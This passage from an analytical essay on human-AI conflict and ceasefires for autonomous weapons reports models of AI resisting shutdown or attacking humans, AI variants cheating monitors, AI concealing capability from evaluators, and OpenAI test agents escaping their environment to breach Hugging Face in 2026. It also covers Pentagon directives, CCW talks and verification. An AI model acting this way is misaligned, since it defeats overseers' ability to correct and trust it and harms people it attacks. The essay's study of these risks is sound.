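Goldstein also doubts that the two sides could keep a war limited. Schelling argued that enemies often restrain themselves without talking, by respecting obvious limits such as a coastline or a ban on gas. Such limits work best when both sides have something similar to lose. But an AI may have no civilians, cities or territory, and its data centres may be inside human cities.

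In Goldstein's numerical example, a limited war is worth 0.4 to each side and a total war 0.1. If one side fights without limits while the other holds back, the first gets 0.3 and the second gets nothing. Holding back is the better choice for a side only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Neither side may be that confident if there are no familiar limits for both to follow.

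A ceasefire usually freezes the front line. With an AI adversary, negotiators might instead have to agree on which data centres it could use and how much electricity it could draw. Monitors could measure the electricity, but they would struggle to show that no copy of the AI was running elsewhere.

Goldstein proposes several remedies. Governments could measure AI capabilities more carefully, run wargames and limit how fast capabilities grow. They could separate civilian AI from military AI, or give AI systems a territory such as Antarctica. He also revives Leo Szilard's 1955 idea of a published "price list", which might match each human city to a computing cluster. Finally, he suggests bringing AI systems into democratic institutions, because democracies rarely fight one another.

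Better measurement and slower growth look like the most useful of these, since they would help even if no AI ever became an adversary. Giving the AI a territory would let monitors watch its border, but the AI would also gain a base outside human control. The case for democracy is weaker because its evidence comes from human voters, who bear the burden of war themselves, and because an AI that could copy itself might outvote everyone else.

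### Rights and enforceable promises

The law professor Peter Salib and Goldstein develop another remedy in more detail in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). Their argument starts from the fact that an AI is legally its developer's property. A company that finds its AI pursuing unwanted goals will want to retrain it or shut it down, and a capable AI that foresees this has a reason to resist.

They model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore gets more by attacking, whatever the other does.

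A contract not to attack would not secure peace, because if the AI broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it. Threats of punishment would add little deterrence, because the AI already expects humans to shut it down. A right not to be deleted would burden humans and bring them little in return, so the AI would expect them to withdraw it.

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies can. An AI might, for example, develop a vaccine in exchange for computing time. A court can enforce a deal of that size, and both sides gain from it. In the model, each deal is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 deals each side has earned more from trade than the 5,000 it would get from a successful surprise attack.

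This calculation gives a deal years from now the same weight as one today. More deals can make up for discounting the future only if the discounting is mild, though Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would in general only mean that more deals were needed. If each deal is worth a fraction δ of the one before, an endless series is worth 3 ÷ (1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. With one deal a day, the AI would have to value next year's trade at no less than about 80% of this year's. An AI that saw a one-in-five chance each year of losing its rights would be close to the point where attacking becomes the better choice. Larger or more frequent deals would make peace more secure.

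Even if trade is worth more than a surprise attack, a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this, and hope that granting AIs rights would show that humans intend to cooperate.

They would withhold other rights: an AI could not freely copy itself, improve itself or keep its activities private, and the law could require it to report how it used its computing power. They accept that an AI might use its earnings to become so powerful that it no longer needed peace, but think trade could last long after AI outperforms people at every task. An AI short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers and save the chips for more valuable work. If it were short of energy, which people also need, this reason to trade would disappear.

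The proposal is meant to prevent a war and would be much less useful for ending one, because an AI already fighting humans would have little reason to trust human courts.

### Copies, updates and broken promises

A state normally remains bound by its treaties when its government changes, but it is less clear what an AI's promise would bind. Salib and Goldstein leave open how to count AI systems, although they think copies with identical goals that can coordinate would act as one party. Updates are more difficult because a new version might have different goals, and humans usually do the updating. A company could retrain an AI and remove the disposition that had made the AI keep its promises.

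Competition between AI variants could have the same effect. Mohseni supposes that variants multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. A variant that leaves humans a share multiplies more slowly than one that cheats by keeping everything, unless the expected penalty for cheating is larger than that share. Suppose honest variants leave humans 10%, while monitors catch half of the cheats and take 15% of the resources of those they catch. The expected penalty is 7.5%, so cheating spreads. If monitors took 50%, the expected penalty would be 25%, and cheats would die out if they started as a small group.

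That result changes if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, because cheating will spread among them too. In this example, once more than 60% of the population cheats, detection becomes too weak to stop cheating from taking over. Monitors from outside the population would avoid the problem. A ceasefire might also apply to a list of computers, whatever software they ran, so that it would still hold after a software update.

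The AI would have at least as much reason to doubt humans. A new government could repeal its rights or tax away its property. One state could also sign an agreement with the AI while another attacked it, much as Israel kept striking Lebanon under a memorandum that only the United States and Iran had signed.

Humans would also be the side losing power, which would give them a motive to strike early. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) presents a game in which human authorities either trust an AGI or try to shut it down first. If humans trust the AGI and it would still do at least as well by fighting as by cooperating, conflict is the only stable outcome. The AGI has more reason to fight if it expects a shutdown, so each side's fear of attack can help cause a war.

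### Inspection and control of hardware

An AI might be a more trustworthy partner than a human leader in one respect, because it could be inspected in ways a person cannot. Inspectors could in principle read its code, examine its reasoning and run copies of it through thousands of simulated crises to test whether it complied with agreements. But access to the code is not enough while developers cannot explain how trained models reach their decisions.

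An AI might also behave differently if it knew humans were testing it. Mohseni considers a rule under which humans halt any AI that proves highly capable. If such systems are fairly rare, each may do better to hide its ability, even if it means no harm. For example, if continuing to operate is worth 100 to an AI and evaluators detect 80% of attempts at concealment, it will hide its ability whenever the burden of doing so is less than 20 on the same scale. The tests then fail when humans most need them, and catching an AI hiding its ability does not show that it is hostile. Mohseni therefore advises against basing a decision to halt AI on capability alone.

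Control of hardware looks like a firmer safeguard for now. Present systems run on chips and electricity that people supply and can cut off. In Mohseni's model, if an AI does not care about humans, human leverage is the share of the AI's output that it would lose without their help plus the share that they could destroy if talks failed. This total must exceed the share of resources that humans need to live as well as they did before AI.

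Suppose humans need 30% of an AI's output. If the AI would lose 20% of its output without them and another 15% in a conflict, it could accept terms that gave them 30%, because it would otherwise lose 35%. If it became more self-sufficient and would lose only 5% without them, its total loss would fall to 20% and it would not accept those terms.

Goldstein compares peace with war, but Mohseni's main reply to both proposals is that a peaceful settlement can still leave humans worse off than before AI existed. Contracts and property rights support trade only while trade is worth more to the AI than breaking the deal, and trade becomes less valuable to the AI as it needs people less.

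The argument assumes that AI will come to need people less and that the damage people can do to AI will not keep pace with its output. Mohseni acknowledges these assumptions but does not prove them. Mohseni cites Matthew Barnett, who argues that an AI that no longer needs humans has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that this is true if the AI wants nothing that humans have, but expects an AI with unlimited goals to compete with humans for land and energy.

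Control of hardware gives humans leverage over an AI only if they act together. If several countries could supply the chips it needs, the AI could buy from whichever asked for the least in return. Rival governments might therefore have to make a deal with one another before any of them could bargain effectively with the AI.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents attacked a company though no one had ordered them to. OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of several models, with their safeguards deliberately reduced, when the agents left the test environment. On 11 July they entered the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face stopped the attack on 13 July by cutting off their access.

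On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack and said it had informed the police. It knew that an autonomous AI agent was responsible but did not know whose it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI publicly identified its own models as responsible on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended.

The incident is weak evidence about war between humans and AI. The agents were looking for answers to a cybersecurity test (Fortune, 2026), and a Hugging Face employee who helped write the technical report on the incident said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". They made no demands, and there was nothing to negotiate. OpenAI acknowledged that their actions did not match the goals of their assigned tasks. The incident does show that agents can do serious damage without hostile aims. But OpenAI owned the models and could stop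 the tests, so this was closer to a state whose weapon went astray than to an AI acting for no state.

The incident is more useful as evidence about attribution. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but could not name the culprit in its first disclosure. Its staff tried to analyse the records with leading commercial AI models, but safety filters blocked the work, so they ran a model on their own computers instead. Even after OpenAI came forward, the two companies gave different accounts of how the attack unfolded.

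OpenAI disclosed in its technical report of 26 August that it had also missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs of what its agents were doing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

These companies were not enemies, and the one responsible identified itself. Between rival states, a five-day delay could be dangerous. Noorzai would allow six hours for a first assessment in Ukraine. In that time, a government might learn that AI agents had attacked it, but not who owned them or whether anyone had ordered the attack. A channel between governments for reporting AI incidents would help only if the owner knew what its agents had done and was willing to admit it.

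## Agreements meant to keep the power to halt in human hands

Governments have made or proposed several arrangements to keep people in charge of military AI, including a channel for reporting incidents. Most of these arrangements aim to prevent unlawful attacks or accidental wars. A government that has agreed to a ceasefire would also need them to help it stop its own machines and show the enemy that they have stopped.

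### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the text of Directive 3000.09, requires tests to show that an autonomous weapon will "complete engagements within a timeframe and geographic area" that match what its commander and operator intend. A weapon that cannot do this must end the engagement or get further input from its operator before continuing. For example, a munition sent to search one valley for two hours should not attack in the third hour, or over the next valley, without further operator input.

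But the directive sets no maximum time or area. A drone that a commander leaves beside a road for eight days could comply if the commander intended it to stay that long. The treaty standard for scattered mines is stricter about time, with limits of 30 and 120 days. A lawyer might argue that a ceasefire changes the commander's intentions, but the commander cannot transmit that change to a weapon without a receiver.

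Two other provisions come closer to requiring recall. Operators must have clear procedures for switching a weapon's functions on and off, and the department must be able to deactivate systems that "demonstrate unintended behavior". The second provision does not fit a ceasefire very well, because a munition that dives on a radar ten minutes after the ceasefire begins is working as its designers intended. The first could help, but the directive does not expressly require a link to every weapon after launch.

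Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. The main exceptions are defensive systems that protect bases, ships or vehicles under an operator's supervision. Exempting these systems also makes sense for a ceasefire, because the operator can intervene. But the deputy secretary of defence can waive the whole review "in cases of urgent military need", which is most likely to arise during a war, and weapons that skipped the review would then be in the field when that war had to end. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws, covers a congressional provision on notification of these waivers.

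The directive also excludes mines and cyber weapons, two of the hardest kinds to halt. It does not define a mine, so the Pentagon might have to decide whether a landed drone counts as one.

An enemy can learn from the directive what American engineers are supposed to build, but the directive gives no outsider a right to see test results or inspect a weapon. It could therefore help the United States keep a promise to stop, but would do little to prove that the United States had kept it.

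### Which version is in force

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. Trump's order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), mainly aims to speed up AI adoption.

The update was still pending in July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since then, so the January 2023 text is probably still in force. Trump also ordered a classified annex to his memorandum, so some limits on military AI may be secret. Secret limits can restrain American forces but cannot reassure an enemy, a problem the Soviet Union also had with Perimeter.

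The memorandum requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". This definition suits a ceasefire better than the directive's wording, because recalling a weapon that works perfectly could count as corrective action. The memorandum also orders officials to ensure that no company or adversary can disable a system that American forces depend on. This is an obvious precaution in wartime, but it would also prevent Washington from giving an enemy a code to stop American drones, and would probably make officials wary of giving one to a neutral monitor.

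Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the short deadline. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision sped up deployment, shortened testing or reduced the scope for human judgment. He later made the argument about low casualties discussed earlier, saying in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that taking people out of decisions to kill makes it "easier for you to go to war".

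The directive now matters more because the Pentagon wants fewer restrictions from its suppliers. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a policy the department ordered earlier in 2026 requires companies to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. If a company cannot forbid its model's use in autonomous weapons, only the law and the Pentagon's own rules limit that use.

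The limited evidence on how well the Pentagon follows such rules is not encouraging. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, and without monitoring a commander cannot take "corrective action". Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's guidelines on responsible AI. The office that teaches staff about the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and the guidelines are not binding.

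The number of systems to watch will probably grow. Hegseth plans an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring the military's scattered drone programmes together by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the command's approved mission to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable uncrewed forces. A single headquarters might be able to pass on an order to stop more quickly, but the quoted mission does not require it to prepare for that.

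### The Geneva talks in 2026

International rules could, in principle, bind both sides of a war. The main talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 treaty that also contains the rules on scattered mines. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

In 2023, the members told a group of government experts to draft elements of an "instrument, without prejudging its nature", so it could be a binding treaty or a declaration with no legal force (United Nations, 2025). The experts had little time in the final year, 2026, with sessions only on 2–6 March and 31 August–4 September, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* from Reaching Critical Will, a group that follows disarmament talks.

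The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to its chair's remarks in a UN transcript. US and Russian delegates had reportedly removed wording on predictability and reliability. A weapon is predictable if its user can foresee what it will do in given surroundings, and reliable if it consistently does what it should. A drone that attacked every lorry it saw, including ambulances, would be predictable but unacceptable. One that correctly identified tanks in tests but behaved erratically in snow would be neither predictable nor reliable in winter.

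If the reports are accurate, the deletion matters for ceasefires because unreliable weapons cause more accidental violations and make it easier to pass off deliberate attacks as malfunctions. An obligation to build reliable weapons would help with both problems, even if nobody could verify compliance perfectly.

Directive 3000.09 requires plans for testing a weapon's reliability under realistic conditions, including enemy action, and Trump's memorandum requires military AI to be reliable, so the United States probably did not object to reliability itself. It may have been unwilling to turn its own policy into an international duty that other governments could accuse it of breaking.

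The experts had earlier supported a different kind of limit, under which states would restrict the types of targets that such weapons attack and the duration and scope of their operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A limit on duration would help a ceasefire directly. But if no maximum duration were specified, each army could choose its own, which is also the weakness of the American directive.

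### What the review conference decided

The members met from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do next. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding instrument. The conference did not agree to this, and the talks ran into the early hours of Saturday, 21 November.

The compromise gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. They may recommend a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Their old mandate was only to formulate elements of an instrument, so this is a modest advance. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) stresses that the decision creates no new restrictions on autonomous weapons.

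Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and campaigners complained that the mandate was too weak. The result was significant only in comparison with what the forum had achieved in more than ten years of discussing the subject.

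Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Support for negotiations looks broader in the UN General Assembly, where a committee approved a resolution in October in which, according to the ICRC, 163 states called for an instrument. These figures are not directly comparable, since a state can vote for negotiations without insisting on a binding treaty soon.

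### The arguments over a treaty

The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. Supporters of the treaty argue that machines cannot make the judgments that protect civilians, and that it may be unclear who is responsible when a machine kills a civilian. They also think waiting is dangerous. Brazil's ambassador, Federico Meyer, complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, and the drones at Zaporizhzhia are evidence of this.

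Opponents reply that the laws of war already apply to every weapon. An army that attacks civilians deliberately, or without trying to distinguish them from soldiers, breaks the law whether a person or software guides its drones. Opponents also argue that autonomy can make attacks more accurate, and that a ban would be premature while governments disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. Agreeing on a definition is difficult because a broad one would cover missile defences that ships have used for decades, while a narrow one would let an army escape the rules by having an operator routinely approve every attack.

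The laws of war do not fully solve the problem of a ceasefire. They can make a government responsible for an unlawful attack, but they do not generally require it to fit its weapons with a timer or receiver that could stop them. If a ceasefire begins at 5 pm, an attack on a radar may be lawful at 4:59 and violate the ceasefire at 5:01, even though the weapon and the target are the same.

Another objection is that rivals would cheat. Trump's memorandum accuses America's competitors of using autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight, and the US commission on AI that opposed a global ban doubted that anyone could verify compliance. This objection is stronger against a complete ban than against rules that outsiders can see being followed or broken. It is also weaker when a state would benefit from following a rule even if its rivals broke it. For example, an army that can recall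 its drones can stop them from hitting its own troops.

A treaty that prohibited attacks on people would spare many lives, but it could leave drones free to attack vehicles and radars after a ceasefire. To help end a war, it would need technical provisions, such as timers, receivers for stop orders and location records. States accepted numerical limits on failure rates for mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 1996, so it is possible to agree on technical limits there.

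The countries that want a treaty could also negotiate one outside the CCW, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did in 1997 after losing patience with it. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of the mine ban. A treaty on autonomous weapons without those three might influence manufacturers and public opinion, but it would not bind the armies whose drones seem most likely to cause trouble.

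### Nuclear weapons and the channel with China

The United States and China have found it easier to agree on nuclear weapons. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their separate accounts of the meeting. The affirmation was a political statement with no definitions, inspections or penalties.

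The statement covers the final decision but not the information behind it. A president could decide alone and still rely on software that had mistaken a satellite launch for an attack. The statement also doesn't specify when a human must decide. Soviet leaders would have switched on Perimeter themselves, perhaps hours before it ordered a launch. A government could claim that such a system was under human control because a person had switched it on.

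The statement doesn't cover conventional weapons either. Autonomous craft that track submarines might make a nuclear power fear for its missiles, even if no machine is allowed to fire a nuclear weapon. Neither side was known to be planning a fully automated arsenal, so neither gave up much in Lima. An official in either country may still use the statement to argue against such a plan, but it provides no way to halt a drone or to verify that one has halted.

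The next agreement followed a summit between Trump and Xi. On 25 September 2026, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. As reported, the agreement does not limit any weapon.

The channel would have to cover military systems as well as commercial ones to be useful after a stray attack. The caller would need to explain which system was involved, whether it was still running, whether other copies might do the same, and what its owner had done to stop it. Officials may not know the answers. OpenAI did not publicly identify its models until eight days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

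A communication channel is also useless if one side won't answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China said the balloon was a civilian craft that had blown off course, while Washington said it was a spy balloon. A stray drone could cause a similar dispute.

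### An Incidents at Sea agreement for machines

In a 2021 paper for CNAS, the political scientist Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a more practical arrangement, an "autonomous incidents" agreement mainly for craft in the air and at sea. It was meant to reduce accidental escalation and make it clearer whether people had intended what a machine did. They modelled it on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union.

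American and Soviet warships followed and harassed one another during the 1960s. In May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement set rules for how the two navies' ships should behave when they met, required them to use recognised signals, and created regular consultations between the navies. It did not limit how many ships either navy could have or where they could sail.

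The table gives the main rules of 1972 and shows how a modern agreement could adapt them. The adaptations are illustrations.

| Rule for crewed ships and aircraft | Possible rule for autonomous craft | What the other side could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Do not endanger the ships you are watching | Stay at least a fixed number of metres away | The distance on radar |
| Do not simulate attacks or aim weapons at the other side | Do not dive towards a crewed ship or track it with a targeting radar | The flight path and radar signals |
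| Use recognised signals when manoeuvring nearby | Transmit an identity code, and turn away within a minute of a standard warning | The code and the turn |
| Give several days' notice of dangerous activities | Announce where and until when autonomous weapons will be active | Whether any operate outside that area or after that time |
| Exchange information about collisions through naval attachés | Name a duty officer who can order the craft to withdraw | Whether the officer answers and the craft leaves |

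The rule on warnings would prevent collisions and also push navies to keep the ability to recall their craft. A craft needs a working receiver to turn away in response to a standard radio signal, and its owner could use the same receiver to order it home.

Software would need more exact rules than people do. During the 1972 talks, the Soviet side wanted fixed minimum distances, but the Americans refused and the navies relied on captains' judgment. A captain can usually tell when he is endangering another ship, but a programmer has to choose the distance at which a drone turns away, such as 500 metres. An opponent who knows that distance can repeatedly steer a boat at the drone to push it off course. A secret margin would make this harder, for instance if the drone turned away at a random distance between 500 and 800 metres.

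The agreement would also have to settle the status of uncrewed craft. In December 2016, a Chinese navy boat seized an American underwater glider near the Philippines while the ship that launched it was nearby. China returned it five days later. Seizing the glider was much less risky than boarding a ship because it had no sailors aboard. A rule that treated uncrewed craft as the property of their state, and forbade either side to seize them except to avert immediate danger, might prevent such incidents.

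The consultations may have been the most valuable part of the 1972 agreement. Officers from the two navies met every year to go through complaints, and they kept doing so in the early 1980s, when relations between their governments were very poor. Because they met largely out of public view, an officer could admit that a captain had behaved badly without embarrassing his country's leaders. Such an admission is hard once leaders have made public claims, as in the disputes between India and Pakistan over who hit what.

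An agreement of this kind works best between forces that are not fighting, because a navy that has decided to attack will not keep 500 metres away. The agreement would therefore do little to stop a war already under way, but it could be useful on the first day of a ceasefire, when armed drones from both sides are close together and neither government wants a collision to restart the war.

### What outsiders can check

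A government that promises to keep people in control of its weapons will find it hard to prove that it is doing so, because a drone's appearance does not reveal its software and an engineer may be able to change a setting in minutes. Inspectors who read the code could not be sure that it was still in place a few hours later. Directive 3000.09 requires proof that engineers can reprogram an autonomous weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Being able to reprogram the weapon quickly makes it safer for its owner but reduces the value of any single inspection.

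Owners will also be reluctant to reveal their code, because an enemy could learn from it how to fool the weapon. Digital fingerprints could remove part of this obstacle. A standard calculation turns software of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing the software almost certainly changes the fingerprint, and nobody can reconstruct the software from it. Each side could give a neutral body the fingerprints of its approved software. If a drone broke the ceasefire, investigators could calculate the fingerprint of the software in the wreckage and check it against the list, without reading the software. A match would show that the drone carried approved software, but not that the software was safe. If there was no match, the owner would have to explain why.

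Inspectors could also check a random sample of drones before anything went wrong. Suppose an army declares 1,000 drones and has loaded forbidden software on 50 of them. Checking 20 at random would find at least one of the 50 about 65% of the time, and checking 60 would raise that to about 96%. The calculation assumes that the army has declared all its drones and doesn't reload the software after the inspectors leave. Small drones such as the plywood Molniya are easy to hide, so the method is better suited to large ships and aircraft.

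Behaviour is easier to check than code. If observers record 300 close encounters and the drones keep their distance every time, the true rate of violations is probably below 1%, because at a 1% rate there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no violations in 300 independent encounters. But this only shows how the drones behave in ordinary conditions. Their owner could load different software just before an attack, and a rare combination of weather and signals might cause a fault that nobody had seen.

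Declared zones, like the buffer zone that Kemp proposes for Ukraine, require even less knowledge of the software. Each zone should have an end time as well as a boundary, so that a government has to announce when its dormant weapons will be harmless.

Logs can help explain a violation afterwards. A drone could record the orders it received, the mode it was in and the object it selected. The army could send a neutral body a digital fingerprint of each day's launch records, and hand over the records themselves only after an incident. The fingerprint would show whether anyone had later altered a record, but not whether the record was accurate when the army wrote it. A drone that explodes may destroy its own log, so the launch crew would need to keep a copy of the drone's orders.

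Hotlines let a government explain itself before the other side retaliates. India and Pakistan's military hotline helped them stop fighting in May 2025, although Pakistan's first call on the day they stopped went unanswered. A useful protocol would set a time limit for answering and require the caller to describe something the other side can check. "We have recalled all drones from this area" is a better message than "this was an accident", because radar can show within minutes whether the drones have turned round.

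Governments could rehearse a halt before they depended on one. During ceasefire talks, each side might agree to ground its drones along one stretch of front for an hour, at a time a mediator chose at short notice. The other side could watch how many of any drones already in the air turned back and how many kept going. Like the foam-filled ship at Haiphong, the drill would give the enemy something to see instead of a written assurance. It would not reveal a landed drone that stayed silent throughout, and an army that could stop for an hour might still decide to attack the next morning.
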